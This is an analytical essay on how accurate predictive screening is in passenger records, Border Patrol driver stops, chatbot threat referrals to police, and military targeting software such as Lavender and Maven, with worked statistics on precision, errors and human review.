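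In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, of which the federal police had supplied 53, customs 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office three. Only 17 had been in use for more than a year. Smugglers change their routes, so a high turnover could mean that officials drop patterns that stop working, but they can only do that well if someone records the result of every match.

### Case C-817/19

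The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger records. The group objected to how much information the records contain and to their collection from all passengers, according to the Court of Justice's summary of the case (CJEU, 2022). It also argued that screening flights within the EU indirectly brought back border controls.

The Court upheld the directive in June 2022 but attached conditions to its use. EU Reporter, a news site, and *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, describe the main ones:

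- Governments may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime that has at least an indirect link with air travel.
- They may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision.
- They must normally delete the records after six months, not five years.
- Staff need clear and objective criteria for checking a match, and passengers must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.
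- Governments may not use self-learning systems.

The ban on self-learning systems follows from the directive's requirement that officials set the criteria in advance. A system that keeps learning could change its criteria without anyone's approval. The Court was also concerned that if nobody can tell why the software flagged a passenger, staff cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot contest it.

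If nobody could explain a model's matches, the Court's concern about review would apply even if engineers had trained the model once and then frozen it. A government might argue that the ban does not cover a frozen model, since the model does not rewrite its own criteria.

The ban may not reduce accuracy much. In the Chicago shooting study, machine learning did only a little better than a simple regression, and governments have far fewer known terrorists to learn from than Chicago had shooting victims.

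Applying the judgment has taken years. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was still advising governments on how to do so in March 2025, in its *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025). Germany has adopted the six-month limit, and its system automatically deleted 585.5 million records in 2025. The limit on flights within the EU seems to have had less effect there. The government says it selects these flights by assessing risk, but by the end of 2025 it had selected every route into Germany from the rest of the EU. That could be lawful if Germany faces a terrorist threat of the kind the Court described, but otherwise it looks very much like the blanket screening the Court ruled out.

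### How a car journey becomes suspicious

The US Border Patrol applies similar methods to drivers, most of whom have not crossed a border. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed how the programme works. The Associated Press report drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records.

Cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each number plate and stores it with the location. Some cameras also capture the driver's face. The agency hides many of the cameras in traffic barrels, and at least one is over 120 miles from the Mexican border. It can also search a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through Flock Safety, a private company that has since paused the arrangement.

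An algorithm then looks for driving that departs from what the agency considers a normal "pattern of life". A driver may attract attention by making a quick trip to the border region, using back roads, hiring a car or appearing to avoid a checkpoint. Tau and Burke could not establish how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an odd route. Smugglers do these things, as do sales representatives, people visiting relatives and drivers who dislike motorways.

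An agent who agrees that a journey looks suspicious may ask local police to stop the car. An officer then finds a traffic offence to justify the stop, such as speeding, a missed turn signal or an air freshener that blocks the view. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the traffic offence conceals the tip. American police may generally stop a driver for any traffic offence they see, even if they have another motive.

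One former official described the software as a more advanced version of what agents had always done, which was to develop hunches about smugglers' routes and find a legal reason to stop a car. This is partly right, and an algorithm may well apply a hunch more consistently than a tired agent. But the software also applies the same hunch to millions of drivers, far more than an agent watching one road at a time could observe.

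### Alek Schott and Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo

In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and went to a business meeting with a female colleague the next morning. Federal agents knew all of this and asked sheriff's deputies to stop him on his way home. The deputies stopped him near San Antonio, held him at the roadside for over an hour and searched his car, but found nothing.

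Schott sued, and his lawyers obtained evidence of a WhatsApp group in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips about drivers. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, had deleted the chat from his phone, but the lawyers recovered some messages. Babb testified that there were "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under Texas traffic law.

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck to Brownsville, Texas, with parcels that immigrant families in South Carolina were sending to Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville stopped him for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol said the truck might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found no contraband. The officer arrested him anyway on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer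 said customers had paid the cash for deliveries.

Prosecutors never charged him, and they dropped an attempt to seize the money, truck and trailer. The employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees. The pattern had wrongly suggested that the truck held contraband, and the officer then treated the cash as a second sign of guilt, even though a company with customers who pay in cash has an innocent reason to carry it.

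### How often the stops find contraband

Two former Border Patrol officials gave very different accounts of how well the programme worked. One, who had worked on it in California, said that 85 per cent of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. The other, from a different part of the border, knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone.

Both could be telling the truth. The first agent may have stopped only the cars he had other information about, while the second was talking about patterns unsupported by other evidence. The 85 per cent would then reflect the agent's judgement as much as the algorithm.

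The figure of 85 per cent precision is very unlikely to describe the algorithm alone. If one car in 1,000 on a road carried contraband, software that precise could flag no more than about 18 of every 100,000 innocent cars, even if it caught every smuggler. Software that relied on a sign as common as a short trip to the border would flag far more.

After finding nothing in Schott's car, Deputy Babb said that this happened "nine times out of 10". Schott's lawyers interpret this as meaning that most of the department's searches find nothing. One deputy's casual remark is weak evidence, though he had no obvious reason to make his own searches sound less successful than they were.

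Traffic pretexts also make the algorithm harder to evaluate, because an auditor cannot connect a search with it if the report mentions only speeding. Babb said he usually wrote that a stop was "subsequent to prior knowledge", which hides where the tip came from. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras. Agents are also more likely to hear about a large seizure than about a search that finds nothing, so they may come to trust patterns that seldom lead to seizures.

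Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and the constitution govern their use. It would not discuss how it uses them, citing national security.

### Financial records

The units that search Americans' financial activity are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed the name in September 2026. At least one team works near Spokane, Washington, and another near Laredo, Texas, according to a summary in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*.

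The name became public because of a traffic stop in Montana. A Border Patrol analyst told the state's highway patrol that a driver, Kyle Olson, had financial activity often associated with illegal drugs. Officers stopped him and said that something was obstructing his number plate. He was driving home to Wisconsin with cannabis edibles, cuttings and hash oil from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. Prosecutors later charged him with driving under the influence.

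Whether this prediction was correct depends on what the team was trying to find. Olson had drugs in the car, so the agency could count the stop as a success. But if the aim was to catch traffickers, a worker at a legal cannabis farm carrying some of its products is a doubtful example. Such a worker might well have bank records that resemble a dealer's. An agency that decides what counts as a success only after the search can make almost any system look accurate.

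The Border Patrol would not say which financial records it monitors or whether it had a warrant. It said its analysis complied with the law and with privacy protections, and that disclosing its methods could endanger agents and the public and compromise investigations. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the patterns secret, since smugglers who knew them could avoid them. But it does little to justify withholding the number of stops and in how many of them agents found anything, because smugglers could not use those totals to plan a route.

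### From a chat to the police

Chatbot companies screen what people write, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Software scans users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger, using tools that include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), lists of banned terms and AI models that reason about a conversation. Trained staff then read the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation.

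OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit.

Decisions about chatbot users are judgements about recent text, not forecasts from a long history of similar cases. Too few users have carried out attacks for a model to learn what distinguishes attackers from other users. A company can train a classifier on chats that its staff have marked as threatening, but the classifier will then learn to predict what worries the staff, which may be a poor guide to who will attack.

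Text can provide direct evidence of intent that a route or a bank record cannot, such as when someone describes a plan to kill a named person. But people also write crime novels, ask about the news and express anger they will never act on. OpenAI accepts that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent, so it has people read the context.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

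In February 2026 a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The company did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

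OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It may now refer someone who has not discussed a target, a method and a time, if staff think violence could be imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company found it today.

That is a real change, but one case is not enough to judge the new threshold. OpenAI has not said how many of the other accounts it banned before the attack would also meet it. Referring them all would seem an easy decision if there were five, but if there were 5,000, the police would have had to find one future attacker among thousands of people months before the shooting. It is also uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, because that depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do about it.

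### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company said in September that 1.2 billion people used its products each week, so it referred roughly one user in six million.

With so few referrals, the false positive rate, or the chance that a harmless user is referred, is tiny even if most referrals are wrong. If 180 of the 200 people referred were planning violence, precision was 90 per cent, and if only ten were, it was 5 per cent.

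The number of referrals also leaves out most of the loss of privacy, which happens when staff read people's conversations. If the software flagged one user in 10,000 over the three months, staff would have read messages from 120,000 people to find the 200. OpenAI has not published how many users the software actually flagged.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' chats in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore volunteered more cases of possible violence in three months than governments asked it for chats in six. Over the same half-year it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports. Many of these concern images or messages that are already illegal, so investigators can check them against the material itself, but they have no such test for a referral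 about future violence.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories in support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

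The other story concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) also covers the case. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

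If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But an arrest does not prove the accusation. The chatbot's missing replies could also matter, because the same message would mean something different if the chatbot had suggested a story or encouraged the idea. The dates imply that police arrested him around 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the 200 from the following quarter.

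Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee judged the threat credible and the company told the police. According to the sheriff, the woman said she used Claude like a diary.

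Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat. That is a crime in itself, so even a conviction would not show that she would have attacked anyone. A company that counted every such charge as a disrupted attack would be partly measuring how often police agreed that a message was alarming.

### Missed attacks, wrongful referrals and privacy

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. In their letters, described in ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they also asked that a chatbot enter a crisis mode if a user interested in guns shows violent or suicidal intent, and stay in it even if the user then says it was role play.

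The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it decides which cases qualify. The Tumbler Ridge attack is the best argument for a lower threshold, because OpenAI had seen the attacker's account and thought it dangerous enough to ban, but told nobody who could have intervened in person.

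A lower threshold would also lead the company to report more novelists, angry teenagers and people with disturbing thoughts they do not want to act on. Some of these people may confide in a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else. If they learn that staff might read their messages and call the police, they may stop writing about violence or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. The company would then lose the warning and the chance to persuade them to get help. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests that some users do not expect anyone to read their messages.

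How confident a company should be before referring someone depends on what happens to that person next, which the company does not control. It could be a visit from a crisis team or 54 days in custody. The prosecutors' suggestion to use crisis teams is one of their best, because it lets a company act on a weaker prediction with less harm to people it refers wrongly.

Companies can also act without reporting a user to anyone. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. This limit applies to users of all ages (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. These limits may irritate a historian, but a mistaken restriction does far less harm than a wrongful referral. Ending a chat does not protect an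 intended victim, though, if the user already has a weapon and a plan.

### The data needed to judge precision

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed itself to publishing the results of its referrals, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it has given no count of the accounts it bans or the chats it ends. To judge the precision of any of these three kinds of screening, an outside reviewer would need:

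- the number of people screened, flagged by software, cleared by staff and referred to an authority
- the reason for each referral, separating database matches from patterns, and threats against a named person from general talk of violence
- what the authority did, including visits, searches, arrests, detention and decisions to take no action
- what it found, such as contraband, a weapon, a written plan or nothing
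- how each case ended, with convictions for preparing an attack counted separately from convictions for the words alone
- a definition of success that the agency or company wrote down before it saw the results

Companies would need help from the police, who may not tell them what happened, but 200 cases a quarter is a manageable number to follow up. If police found signs of real preparation in 20 of them, the estimated precision would be about 10 per cent, with a likely range of roughly 6 to 15 per cent. That estimate would be accurate enough to decide whether a referral should lead to a conversation or an arrest.

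Recall is harder to measure. After each serious attack, a company could check whether the attacker had an account and whether its software or staff had detected any warning signs, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. It could also ask independent experts to review a random sample of cases its staff had dismissed.

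## Choosing military targets from past data

Target-recommendation software searches intelligence records and proposes people or places to attack. An army that bombs the wrong person cannot undo the mistake, whereas a court can release an innocent person held for weeks because of a chatbot company's mistaken referral. The software also differs from crime forecasting in what it predicts and in how much anyone learns afterwards.

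Targeting software usually estimates a hidden fact about the present, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether soldiers are using a building. A burglary forecast, by contrast, predicts an event that a victim will probably notice. Armed groups do not publish membership lists, so most of the labels used to train targeting software are earlier judgements by intelligence officers.

After a strike there is no trial, and investigators often cannot reach the site. In *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions there. US forces have confirmed five. With 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed, civilians could be from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the dead, and some of those reported as militants may have been misidentified.

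### People, objects and stored records

"AI targeting" covers several tasks that go wrong in different ways. One is ranking people by how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. The software may pick out a harmless man because his phone contacts or movements look like a fighter's, and an officer needs separate evidence, such as an informant's account, to discover the mistake.

Object-detection software looks for vehicles, weapons or people in drone and satellite images. The Pentagon's Project Maven does this, among other things. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better. An analyst can check a detection against the same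 image, but the image may not show who is in a vehicle.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they had been driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it a threat.

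Software can also *retrieve a stored target record*. Armies keep databases of sites' coordinates and descriptions, and a program can select and rank entries for a particular operation. Even a program that works perfectly may recommend a barracks that has since become a school. Checking recent imagery would usually reveal the mistake.

### Lavender

The best-known system for scoring people is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation with its sister outlet Local Call, relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Conversation distinguishes Lavender from the related systems Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the army when a man marked as a target returns home, often to his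 family.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. The investigation also cites a book in which the commander of Israel's electronic intelligence unit suggests signs that such a machine could use. One is sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Others are frequent changes of phone or address, but people who have fled their homes in a war also change both often.

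Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on the threshold. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

In the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt these lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take about 18 years of full-time work. The 20-second check might reveal a mistake if a woman was using a militant's old phone, but not if his brother was using it.

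The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less clearly over the checks, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in practice. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is fairly strong evidence that some approvals were hurried. The exact figures are less certain, since neither the military nor the journalists have published the records behind them. The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk, later reported by the Guardian, in which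 an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find unknown militants by their similarity to known ones.

### An error rate of 10 per cent

The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, based on a manual check of several hundred of the people it had marked. This is the share of flags that were wrong, so precision was about 90 per cent. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the whole list were not militants. If the check covered 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people.

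By Bayes' rule, such high precision is more plausible here than in a search for a few terrorists, because militants were a much larger share of the population. If Gaza had 40,000 militants, they made up about 1 in 58 people. Even so, to achieve that precision, Lavender could have wrongly flagged only about 0.16 per cent of everyone else.

The 10 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer told the journalists that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a wrongly marked civil defence worker as a correct result.

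The error rate also does not measure how many militants the software missed, because the check covered only people it had marked. With 33,300 correct names, the software would have identified 83 per cent of militants if Gaza had 40,000 of them and 56 per cent if it had 60,000.

Bystanders do not enter the calculation either. Suppose an army bombs the homes of 100 men on a target list, 90 of whom are militants, and each strike kills the man and three relatives who are not militants. The error rate is 10 per cent, but 310 of the 400 dead are not militants. A perfectly accurate list would only reduce that number to 300. How many people die alongside each target depends on where and when the army attacks and how many civilian deaths its commanders will accept.

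### Project Maven in Somalia

Maven began as an effort to find objects in drone footage, and its first models were trained on thousands of hours of video from Somalia. US forces introduced Maven's AI at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines images, radar, text and other intelligence on one screen.

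Shabibi's study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars and the Intercept published it together in November 2026. The table uses the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
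| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, since the earlier figure represents only about nine strikes.

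The US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack, as The War Horse describes. His administration also let less senior officers approve strikes. The stricter rules therefore applied for about two thirds of the "before" period and none of the "after" period. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without AI.

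The figures cannot show that Maven caused the deaths. They also cannot show that it failed to prevent others, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it. Shabibi justifiably concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm.

A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, from the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes did. If so, the military could not make the comparison either.

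Evidence on outcomes is also becoming scarcer. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that Africa Command, which runs the campaign, stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

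The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not damaged by an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the US government rejected the report and had not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's own findings. The Pentagon still had not published them by late October.

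The evidence that old target data contributed to the strike is strong, though much of it comes from unnamed officials. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated data might be the cause. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to a US strike. Sources quoted by KEYT, an American broadcaster, said the military believed the site was a Guard naval base.

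Officers should have had several chances to correct the entry. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, reports that officers are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against recent imagery. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their computer systems did not share information. Sgourdou (2026), of HuffPost Greece, cites a CNN report that military staff also ignored warnings about old information in the database.

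### What AI did at Minab

AI's role is much less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for the Iran campaign. This establishes that the military used AI widely, but not what AI did in this case.

Bloomberg gave the most specific account, based on interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school a Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

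In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had instead emphasized human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The two accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update a record, Maven may then have retrieved it, and other people approved the attack. None of these accounts describes a model misclassifying an image of the school as a base.

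The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude chose the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

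Nobody has shown that slower planning would have saved the school, and officers can make deadly mistakes without a program that ranks targets. Lawfare notes that a US strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and that another in 2021 killed ten civilians whom US forces had misidentified.

Speed still matters because an army that strikes faster acts on more old records before anyone finds the errors in them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one record in 200 wrongly described a civilian site as military, the first 1,000 targets would include five such sites and the 13,000 would include 65. Checking each of the first 1,000 targets for an hour would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. That seems feasible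 for a large military, so a high pace of attack need not rule out careful checks.

### Software that protects civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it could prevent many of these mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians were harmed. In some cases, nobody had noticed that civilians were in the area of fire. Software could detect people walking into view, compare a target with the latest satellite image, or flag records that nobody had reviewed for years.

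The study also found that when commanders in Afghanistan stressed both effectiveness and sparing civilians, their forces looked for safer ways to complete the same missions. This is good evidence that some civilian deaths are avoidable, but it is more about commanders' instructions than the capabilities of software.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

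A weak model may be good enough to check proposed targets for civilian sites, because its false alarms do little harm. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and the model flags four of them but also wrongly flags 50 military sites. Its precision is only 7 per cent, which would be an indefensible basis for bombing anyone, but here a flag only means that analysts must look at the target again. If each look takes an hour, 54 hours of work might prevent four strikes on civilian sites.

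There is little evidence that armies have achieved such benefits. Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's reply includes no supporting figures. Armies could test the software on old targets whose true use is now known, including the school in Minab, and count the errors it finds and the valid targets it wrongly flags. The test would need to include cases that the software's developers had not seen.

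Even software that made each strike safer could increase total civilian deaths. If it halved civilian deaths per strike but the army carried out three times as many strikes, the total would rise by 50 per cent. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If he is right, the humanitarian argument depends on commanders using some of the time they save to check targets instead of adding more.

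### Learning from past strikes

A model trained on records of past strikes can learn the errors in those records. The Intercept (2019) describes a US strike in Somalia after which Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The dead included a woman and a child, whom the command acknowledged as civilians a year later. A model trained on the original announcement would have treated both as examples of terrorists.

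Suppose an army's files list 1,000 people it has killed as militants, but 100 of them were traders attacked for driving pickup trucks at night. A model trained on these files may learn to treat driving a pickup at night as a sign of being a militant. If the developers test it on other records from the same army, every trader it wrongly flags will count as a correct answer. The army then attacks more traders and adds them to the files as militants. This would be a feedback loop like the one in drug patrols, except that the people who could best contradict the record are dead.

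No public evidence shows that Lavender or Maven learns from the results of strikes in this way, though Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, which is a similar problem.

Reports from families, hospitals and groups such as Airwars could help correct the labels, much as victims' calls limit the feedback loop in burglary data. An army would have to investigate those reports and correct its files when the reports were right. It could also record how it identified each person it killed, and label doubtful cases "unknown" so that they don't enter a model's training data as confirmed militants.

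## Human review, audits and public disclosure

Agencies that act on predictions often promise that a person will check each recommendation first. Some also publish details of how they use the software or let auditors test it. Human review is the easiest to promise because agencies already employ the officers who will do it.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice, perhaps because it conflicts with what they already believe.

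Suppose software sends the same 100 recommendations to three reviewers, and 20 of them are wrong.

| | Accepts everything | Rejects half at random | Checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 0 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% | 94% |

The reviewer who rejects at random overrides the software 50 times, and the careful one only 23 times. An agency therefore can't prove that its reviewers are careful by publishing how often they override the software. It could learn more by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' work, as airports do with test items in baggage.

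### Judges with risk scores

Most of the research on real decisions comes from American courts, where judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this work. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases and gave some judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

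The 70 per cent agreement rate overstates the score's influence, because a judge who never saw the score would often make a decision that matched it. The trial could also have missed a change of a few percentage points in the error rates. Still, the trial is good evidence that the score did not greatly improve or worsen decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time, and Kentucky's judges also moved back towards their old habits. This is reassuring about courts, but it may not apply to an officer using an app. The officer may have only the score, whereas a judge usually also has a case file and lawyers who can challenge the score.

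Overriding a score can improve a decision or make it worse. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses. The algorithm also lacked this information, but an out-of-state address said little about the risk.

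### Police officers with AI advice

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law estimated the chance that a defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could change their own. The researchers attributed this second estimate at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participants, but the number was the same whichever source they named. Someone who moved from 40 per cent to 50 after seeing an estimate of 60 gave the advice half the possible weight.

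Most participants (79 per cent) gave the advice less than half the possible weight. But they gave the algorithm's advice about 6 per cent more weight than the judge's, even though many said they distrusted algorithms. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Asking officers whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

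For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented imaginary crimes to 124 Dutch police officers and collected 294 responses. A mock AI system recommended where to wait for fleeing suspects. Some of its advice matched what officers had told the researchers they would expect, such as robbers escaping by motorway, and some went against it. Officers trusted the matching advice more, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A short explanation of the advice made no significant difference.

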